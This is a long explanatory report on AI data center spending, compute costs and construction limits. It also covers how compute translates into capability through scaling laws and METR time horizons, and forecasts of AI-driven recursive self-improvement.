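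The estimated cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the figure is for server power or total power. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

Electricity is a small part of a data center's annual cost. The inputs to Epoch AI's cost model (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers drawing 71% of their capacity on average, and 14% extra for cooling and losses) imply that a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, out of a total of $8.5 billion. Foxconn's figure for electricity is $1.3 billion. But a finished site full of chips and without power would waste about $650 million a month, more than a year's electricity costs in Epoch AI's model. This is why developers install costly gas turbines on site when a grid connection would take too long.

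### From dollars to FLOP

The four largest builders expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. A rough calculation shows how much computing that could buy:

1. If 75% goes to AI data centers, and the rest to warehouses, satellites and ordinary cloud computing, that leaves $548 billion.
2. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $548 billion buys 12.4 gigawatts of server capacity.
3. Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene each have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, 12.4 gigawatts holds about 15 million.
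4. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at its peak. Running all year at 25% of that speed, 15 million of them would do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is enough for about 1,200 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each assumption could be wrong by a good deal, however.

| Assumption | Value used | Plausible range | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on AI data centers | 75% | 60–90% | −20% to +20% |
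| Cost per gigawatt | $44 billion | $35–60 billion | +26% to −27% |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 1.2 million | 0.8–2 million | −33% to +67% |
| Share of peak speed reached | 25% | 15–35% | −40% to +40% |

If every assumption erred in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 3 × 10²⁸ or as high as 4 × 10²⁹. The high figure depends most on the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The low figure depends most on utilization, which Denain and Wu assume is much lower for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model improves by trial and error and spends most of its time producing text.

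Judging by world chip sales, the example's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents is probably a little low. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of 20 million to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would add 20–40 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would get 14–28 million of these if they kept their 71% share. The example's figure, which leaves out Oracle, is toward the bottom of that range.

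The 12.4 gigawatts won't all be running by the end of 2026, since some of the money pays for buildings that open later. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of server capacity in late November 2026. The example implies that four companies are buying nearly that much additional capacity with one year's budget.

### The largest sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to forecast that five US sites would each pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. A year later, three of them had probably passed it. The table lists four of the five, along with Hyperion, a larger site that Meta is still building.

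| Site | Owner | User | Server power, November 2026 | Planned | One gigawatt of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 | Forecast for February 2026, probably reached after May |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 | Forecast for January, probably reached around March |
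| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,200 MW of total power in 2026 | Forecast for July, roughly reached by November |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | More than 1,360 MW by late 2026 | Forecast for May, probably not yet reached |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta and Blue Owl funds | Meta | Under construction | 1,632 MW in 2028 | First phase forecast for January 2028 |

*Power and forecasts: Epoch AI. The outcomes are inferred from its power and chip estimates, which do not record the date each site passed one gigawatt.*

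Colossus 2 is now the largest site, though it may have been the last to start. SpaceXAI planned to take it from bare ground to a gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI forecast that it would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it did, though later in the year than expected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 megawatts on November 6, behind New Carlisle. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's estimate was 1,246 megawatts. The additional 300 megawatts of servers probably took longer than those three weeks or so to install. Epoch AI revises its figures when new pictures or permits arrive, so one revision can reflect months of work.

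Amazon's data center in New Carlisle draws more power than the one in Abilene but has less compute, 818,000 H100-equivalents compared with about 1,019,000. This is because Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium2 chips, which do fewer calculations per watt than the Nvidia chips that Abilene mostly uses.

Meta started the Prometheus campus as an ordinary data center project in 2017 and converted it for frontier AI in early 2025. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the campus would grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Epoch AI's latest estimate is about half that. Part of the gap may come from how the campus is defined, because Meta also links nearby rented data centers to the same training cluster. Epoch AI's estimates are also rough, with about one in five off by a factor of more than 1.4.

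Expected completion dates for the next group of sites have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by September 2027, and it now expects the second quarter of 2028. With 2,263 megawatts of server power, Fairwater would be the largest site Epoch AI tracks. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, and it now expects 2028.

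Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled about every ten months, more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

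### What holds construction up

Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because outside GPU capacity was delivered late. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some of the contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster. IREN, one of Microsoft's suppliers, earned $200 million from AI cloud services in its latest quarter. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN moved its target of more than $4 billion a year, five times that rate, into 2027. At $44 billion per gigawatt, Microsoft's cut equals only about a tenth of a gigawatt, but it shows that even a company with cash and customers can't always spend its budget on time.

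**Chips, packaging and memory.** TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. It also does much of the packaging, which joins each processor closely to stacks of fast memory so that data can move quickly between them. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of that memory. A shortage of any of the three holds up the whole accelerator, and new supply is slow to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years and a new factory takes four to five.

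Output has still grown quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled to about two million H100-equivalents.

A utility may have to build power lines and substations before it can connect a data center site as large as a city to the grid. Speculators make the wait longer by requesting power for "phantom" data centers that they have no firm plans to build, and the utility has to work out which requests are real. Building a gas plant on the site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but developers then have to wait for turbines, because only a few companies make large ones. In the past, US plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts took two to six years to build.

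In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double their use in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. It expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. It found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that companies won't build all of them.

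The agency's projection is low compared with current spending. It has AI's annual electricity use rising by about 385 terawatt-hours over five years, which equals a constant draw of 44 gigawatts. If sites draw 71% of their maximum, that requires about 62 gigawatts of new capacity, or about 12 gigawatts a year worldwide. In the example above, four companies buy 12.4 gigawatts of servers in 2026 alone, and those servers need about 14 gigawatts with cooling. Either the projection is too low, or companies will struggle to connect everything they are paying for.

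**Local opposition.** A local board can stop a project even when it has money and chips. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission set aside an Amazon proposal because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reported in January 2026. Residents who object usually worry about noise, water, land and electricity costs, although some proposed laws to halt data centers are about AI safety. The benefits to a town can be modest because a data center employs few people once it is running, most states charge no sales tax on its equipment, and many local governments reduce its property tax. A 6% sales tax on $30 billion of equipment would raise $1.8 billion.

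In March 2026, large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centers need, so that households wouldn't have to. They can easily afford this, since electricity is a small part of their costs. The pledge is voluntary, and regulators still decide how utilities divide the cost of the grid among customers. It also doesn't shorten the wait for turbines or transformers. If data centers outbid other buyers for gas and equipment, household bills could rise even if every company kept its promise.

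Developers often take a rejected data center proposal to another town, so local opposition probably delays computing power more than it reduces the total. Electricity seems the hardest limit to overcome in the next few years. A company can pay more for chips or buy them from another designer, but it can't always get electricity sooner by paying more.

### Why larger projects may slow growth

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in AI developers' compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A developer that wants $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. Spending $3 billion may mean building a new data center over one to two years, and spending $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year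 to the lead time.

Investors don't know how much revenue AI will generate as it becomes more capable, so they are likely to expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before funding the next. Longer projects make them wait longer for that evidence.

At the time, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. Without delays, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected delays to push this back to around 2035. A simplified calculation gives about the same dates. Reaching a trillion dollars takes about six doublings. At 2.2-fold growth a year, each doubling takes about ten and a half months, so all six take just over five years. If each doubling takes 3.6 months longer than the one before, the sixth takes about two and a half years, and the total is almost ten years.

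Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large. Investors might not wait for results, and governments or companies in a hurry could shorten construction. A slowdown in total compute also wouldn't affect training runs immediately, because a developer could shift compute to them from other work for a year or two.

The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. It also finds that the computing power of newly sold chips worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The data show a possible recent slowdown, but it is too small to be statistically significant.

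Companies have avoided the problem partly by signing contracts into the 2030s before knowing how profitable the current data centers will be. Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity that another company had already built, paying up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. They could then grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even as chips improve. Epoch AI thinks that would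 be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown therefore still looks likely, but toward the end of the decade rather than in 2027.

### Training, experiments and inference

Much of this compute goes to work other than training released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, making artificial training data, and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax excluding its video model.

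A developer far behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's spending fits this idea somewhat and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Because chips often sit idle between experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

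R&D used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs took 10–23% of that half, they used about 5–11% of the company's total compute, and experiments and other research used 39–45%.

Anthropic spends more on compute for research and development than on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI infers from press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, and its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of that money went to serving customers, despite the growth in sales.

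These figures leave out some inference, because when a business uses Anthropic's models through a cloud company's own service, the cloud company may supply the computers. Epoch AI estimates that including those computers would have added roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If the same held in 2026 and Anthropic used a third of its own compute to serve customers, inference would be about 47% of the larger total, close to OpenAI's share in 2025.

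## How more computing power raises AI capability

A developer can use compute to improve AI in two main ways. It can train a larger model on more data, or run more experiments to find methods that get better results from the same chips. If spending grew more slowly, the slowdown in progress would depend on how much each one helps.

### What scaling laws predict

As developers train language models with more compute, the models' errors fall along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is a measure of how wrong those predictions are. DeepMind researchers fitted the best-known formula in 2022, in work usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained:

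L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of data, takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train and has a predicted loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split so that parameters and data each grow about 3.2-fold, the predicted loss is 1.86. This small drop is almost 30% of the loss that can be removed. Another tenfold increase would remove almost 30% of what was left. Each further reduction of the same proportion therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before, which is why steady progress has needed exponential growth in compute.

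The formula predicts loss, but users care about what a model can do. A small improvement in prediction might make the difference between a program that works and one that doesn't, or it might not matter to users. Researchers therefore also need to measure capability to see how more compute affects it.

### How fast training runs are growing

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that using more compute for initial training was still improving models. But a growing share of the gains came from techniques developers apply afterwards, such as refining a model for particular kinds of work and letting it use more compute to reason before answering.

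Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost of the largest training runs roughly triples annually. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170–340 million at the rental prices used earlier. At that rate of compute growth, developers would be doing runs ten times as large about a year and a half later, for $1–2 billion each.

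Company accounts are roughly consistent with this. OpenAI spent about $480 million on the final training runs of all the models it released in 2024, if Epoch AI's 9.6% share is right. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent around $6 billion on compute and infrastructure for purposes other than serving customers. If 10–23% of that went to final runs, as at the three developers Epoch AI studied, those runs cost $0.6–1.4 billion. That sum would be spread across several models, and Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its spending.

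Most of the rest of the research budget pays for experiments. A team might train dozens of small models to compare ways of selecting data, then use the best one in the next large run. The resulting gains, which researchers call algorithmic progress, let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A method that halves the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

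### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. METR times people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, most of which a computer can mark. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

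A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

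METR timed experts who were new to each task, so a two-hour task in the test is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the project.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% range 5.3–66) |
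| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

*The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a newer set of tasks and is not strictly comparable.*

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised this slightly, to 196 days, after enlarging its set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative.

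METR's original tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. But paying experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

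Errors in the recorded times people took on tasks affect METR's time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis of the older tasks, adjusting for people who failed and for tasks that few had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

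### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect time horizons to compute with a short piece of mathematics. They begin by assuming that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. If better methods double A, the effect is the same as doubling C.

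They then need to explain where better algorithms come from. They assume that progress depends on the compute used for experiments, E, and becomes harder as the easy ideas run out:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stayed constant while A rose, the right-hand side would shrink and algorithmic progress would slow. If E grew very quickly, progress would speed up until A had caught up. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the two effects balance, which happens when

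growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A gets most of the way to this balance within months if compute grows at its recent rate.

The next step is to combine the two routes. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute, A × C, rises by 1%. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, and so

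growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute.

Time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that γ was also constant. The whole multiplier is then fixed, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves too.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so "half the growth" of a quantity that quadruples every year means that it doubles every year.

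Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and they quote an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same. If compute for experiments also grew tenfold, algorithms would eventually become about 8.9 times as efficient, and the time horizon would be about 7.7 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the larger training run would account for slightly more than half of this gain and the experiments for the rest.

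This version of the theory assumes that researchers have more ideas than they can test, so progress depends on adding chips rather than researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the equations and assumed that OpenAI's workforce kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labor made little difference. AI labor could matter much more, because if AI does the research, progress could accelerate without more hardware.

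AI already seems to be helping with AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

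### A test on Llama and Qwen

Historical data alone can't show that compute caused the longer time horizons. Compute, staff, revenue and time horizons all grew exponentially, and any two exponentially growing quantities will look proportional. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differ in compute but not in algorithms.

The researchers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include models of different sizes trained with similar methods. For Llama, they measured time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they estimated the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

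The line fits fairly well. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points range from the smallest models to ones with roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

The gains leveled off at the top of the range, however. Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same data, so the largest had fewer tokens per parameter than ideal. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have achieved each model's loss with a better balance of size and data. When they used this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

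Some leveling off remained, and a curve that allowed for it fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. It covers only two families and checks only the effect of training compute. Their claim that more experiments produce better algorithms at a steady rate depends on the assumed equation.

They also estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They get this figure by attributing to algorithms the growth in time horizons that compute alone doesn't explain. The 95% range runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the data show that algorithms improved quickly but give only a rough idea of the rate.

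### The 2025 projection and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They projected that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 if the past trend continued, but in 2033 with the planned slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay this by seven years.

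Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them later, after more years of slow growth. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is only about two years, but it grows to seven if returns to compute also diminish, as the leveling off might suggest.

GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of roughly one week in November 2026, earlier than projected. If the time horizon had followed the old trend of doubling every seven months from GPT-5's result, it would have been about ten hours by then. A one-month task is about 170 working hours, two more doublings away. AI would reach that length in mid-2027 at the current pace, and by the end of 2028 even if each doubling took a year.

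Faster growth in compute doesn't explain the difference. In OpenAI's past data, compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate, so tenfold annual growth in time horizons should have needed roughly tenfold growth in compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Its spending on compute is now tripling each year, which also gives about fourfold growth in computing power if chips improve 1.4-fold a year. If the old relationship still held, time horizons would double about every six months. Something else has been adding to progress, and the obvious candidates are better training methods and AI's help with research.

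The projected slowdown also isn't due to start until 2028, and OpenAI's plans have probably grown in the meantime. The Information's headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, while the company's 2025 agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon total $588 billion, possibly over a longer period. If OpenAI can pay for all of this, compute growth will slow later or less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and the delay will be shorter. Their central point would still apply eventually, because no company can triple its spending indefinitely.

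### What a slower rise in spending would do

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what to expect from the next year's budgets. The four largest builders' capital spending is on course to rise 78%, from about $410 billion in 2025 to $730 billion in 2026. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027, it would rise by only 37%. Suppose chips give 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year.

1. In 2026, the computation that the spending buys grows by a factor of 1.78 × 1.4, or 2.49.
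2. In 2027, it grows by a factor of 1.37 × 1.4, or 1.92.
3. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.913 and 0.651.
4. The ratio of 0.651 to 0.913 is 0.71, so time-horizon growth would be about 29% slower.

The time horizon would double about every five months instead of every 3.6. It would still grow about fivefold in a year, down from tenfold.

| Capex in 2027 | Change in time-horizon growth | Doubling time, if 3.6 months in 2026 |
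|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (no increase) | 63% slower | 9.8 months |
| $850 billion | 46% slower | 6.7 months |
| $1 trillion | 29% slower | 5.0 months |
| $1.3 trillion | No change | 3.6 months |

Spending would have to reach $1.3 trillion just to maintain the current growth rate. If spending stayed flat, capability would still improve, because each year's money would buy better chips.

But capex is a poor substitute for R&D compute in this calculation, partly because developers use all the chips they have, not only the ones that arrived this year. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 30 million arrive in 2026, the total grows 2.5-fold. If deliveries then grow 1.92-fold, as in the example, about 58 million arrive in 2027 and the total grows about 2.15-fold. Growth in the total would slow by 16%, a little over half the slowdown that capex suggests.

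A change in capital spending affects research only after a delay, since some of the money pays for buildings that open later. Higher component prices also raise capital spending without adding any chips.

Capex figures also don't show who uses the machines. Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while, but they may have to devote a larger share of it to customers. If a developer's compute tripled while R&D's share fell from 50% to 40%, its R&D compute would grow only 2.4-fold, and the theory implies that time-horizon growth would be about 20% slower than if the share had stayed at 50%.

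The 29% is therefore best read as an illustration of how sensitive progress is to spending. It is not a forecast for 2027.

### Whether longer tasks mean more useful work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, partly stated requirements and knowledge of recent events. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the original set, though those models are now old.

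*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses companies' records of their own AI use to compare models' performance on tasks set by OpenAI and Google staff with estimates of the same models' METR horizons. At 80% reliability, the horizon for these real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam converted those estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. Some of the tasks staff set may also have been impossible for anyone.

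Naam finds that the gap between test tasks and real tasks has been widening, and according to Faisal it has roughly tripled since June. If that continues, extra compute will improve test results faster than useful work. A constant gap would not matter much for the effect of compute, because if real tasks were always 30 times harder than test tasks, both horizons would grow at the same rate and real work would just reach each milestone later.

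The results also vary widely by type of work. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference. An agent that succeeds almost half the time on a three-hour task can save a researcher a lot of work, but it can't be left to run the project unsupervised.

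Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. METR's November update had a similar result for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The best attempt, from Claude Opus 5.5, was close, however. Faisal describes it as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

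Minutes of human work may also be an uneven scale of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the assumption of a constant return to compute, since part of the past growth was easier to achieve. It also makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because it happened on the harder part of the scale.

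*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this criticism further, arguing that no existing measure has units that always represent the same improvement, so statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" describe the measure as much as the AI. This is a fair warning about headlines, but it matters less for a practical question such as when AI will be able to do a month of programming, because there people want to know about the length of the task itself.

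### Data, reinforcement learning and thinking time

According to the Chinchilla formula, extra compute would help less if developers ran out of good text. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07 if the data can grow along with the model, but by less than 0.05 if the data stay fixed and all the extra compute goes into a larger model. With the data fixed, no increase in model size could lower the loss by more than about 0.08 in total. The leveling off in the Llama family is probably a mild case of the same problem, since the larger models had no extra data.

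Bengio and colleagues list data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Developers can work around a data shortage by having models write artificial training data or learn from their own successes through reinforcement learning. Both methods use compute to produce new training material, so a shortage of human text is less of a limit than it looked when models trained almost entirely on text from the internet.

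Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A program can confirm in seconds that code passes its tests, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way, and that progress on a fourth measure had not sped up in the same way. METR's tasks are also mostly checkable, so they may show the effect of compute where it is largest.

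Some of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. If a developer raises the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 30%, it increases reinforcement learning 30-fold without buying more chips, but it can't do that again. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. If such shifts account for much of the recent acceleration, time horizons should return to a slower trend even if spending keeps growing. The Llama and Qwen test doesn't capture this effect because both families date from 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a major part of training.

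Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it use more compute on each problem. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. Whitfill and colleagues leave the compute used to run models out of their figures, so their equations can't distinguish a better model from one that uses more compute on each problem.

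A larger training run is a single expense that improves every answer, while extra thinking during inference adds to the cost of each answer. If a hard task needs ten times as much inference, a data center can do a tenth as many of them. Some researchers at AI companies run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen. As more research depends on such agents, a developer has to divide its chips between running experiments and running the AI that designs them.

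## AI that does AI research, and forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive

The proportional link between compute and capability holds only while chips, rather than researchers, limit progress. AI could break this link if it became good at research. It would find better training methods, which would produce better AI, which would find the next methods sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a small early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

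If the loop became strong enough, progress would accelerate even without more chips. The date of superintelligence would then depend much less on companies' data center spending in 2027 and 2028.

### What has to hold

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would happen. Their equation for research adds labor to the one in the previous section:

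growth rate of A ∝ F(E, L)^λ ÷ A^β

As before, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. L is research labor, and F combines labor and compute into a single amount of research effort.

L is the number of human researchers plus the number of copies of an AI that can do their job. A developer can run more copies by buying chips or by making the AI more efficient. If A, the AI's efficiency, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve efficiency further without new hardware.

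If research progress depends only on labor and AI does nearly all of that labor, each doubling of A doubles the workforce. This speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ exceeds β by 0.32, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and A grows a thousandfold in about 27 months. If β exceeds λ by 0.32, the same growth takes almost 17 years.

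Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ ÷ β, just below the threshold of 1. That estimate is far too rough to settle the question, and it treats compute as the only input.

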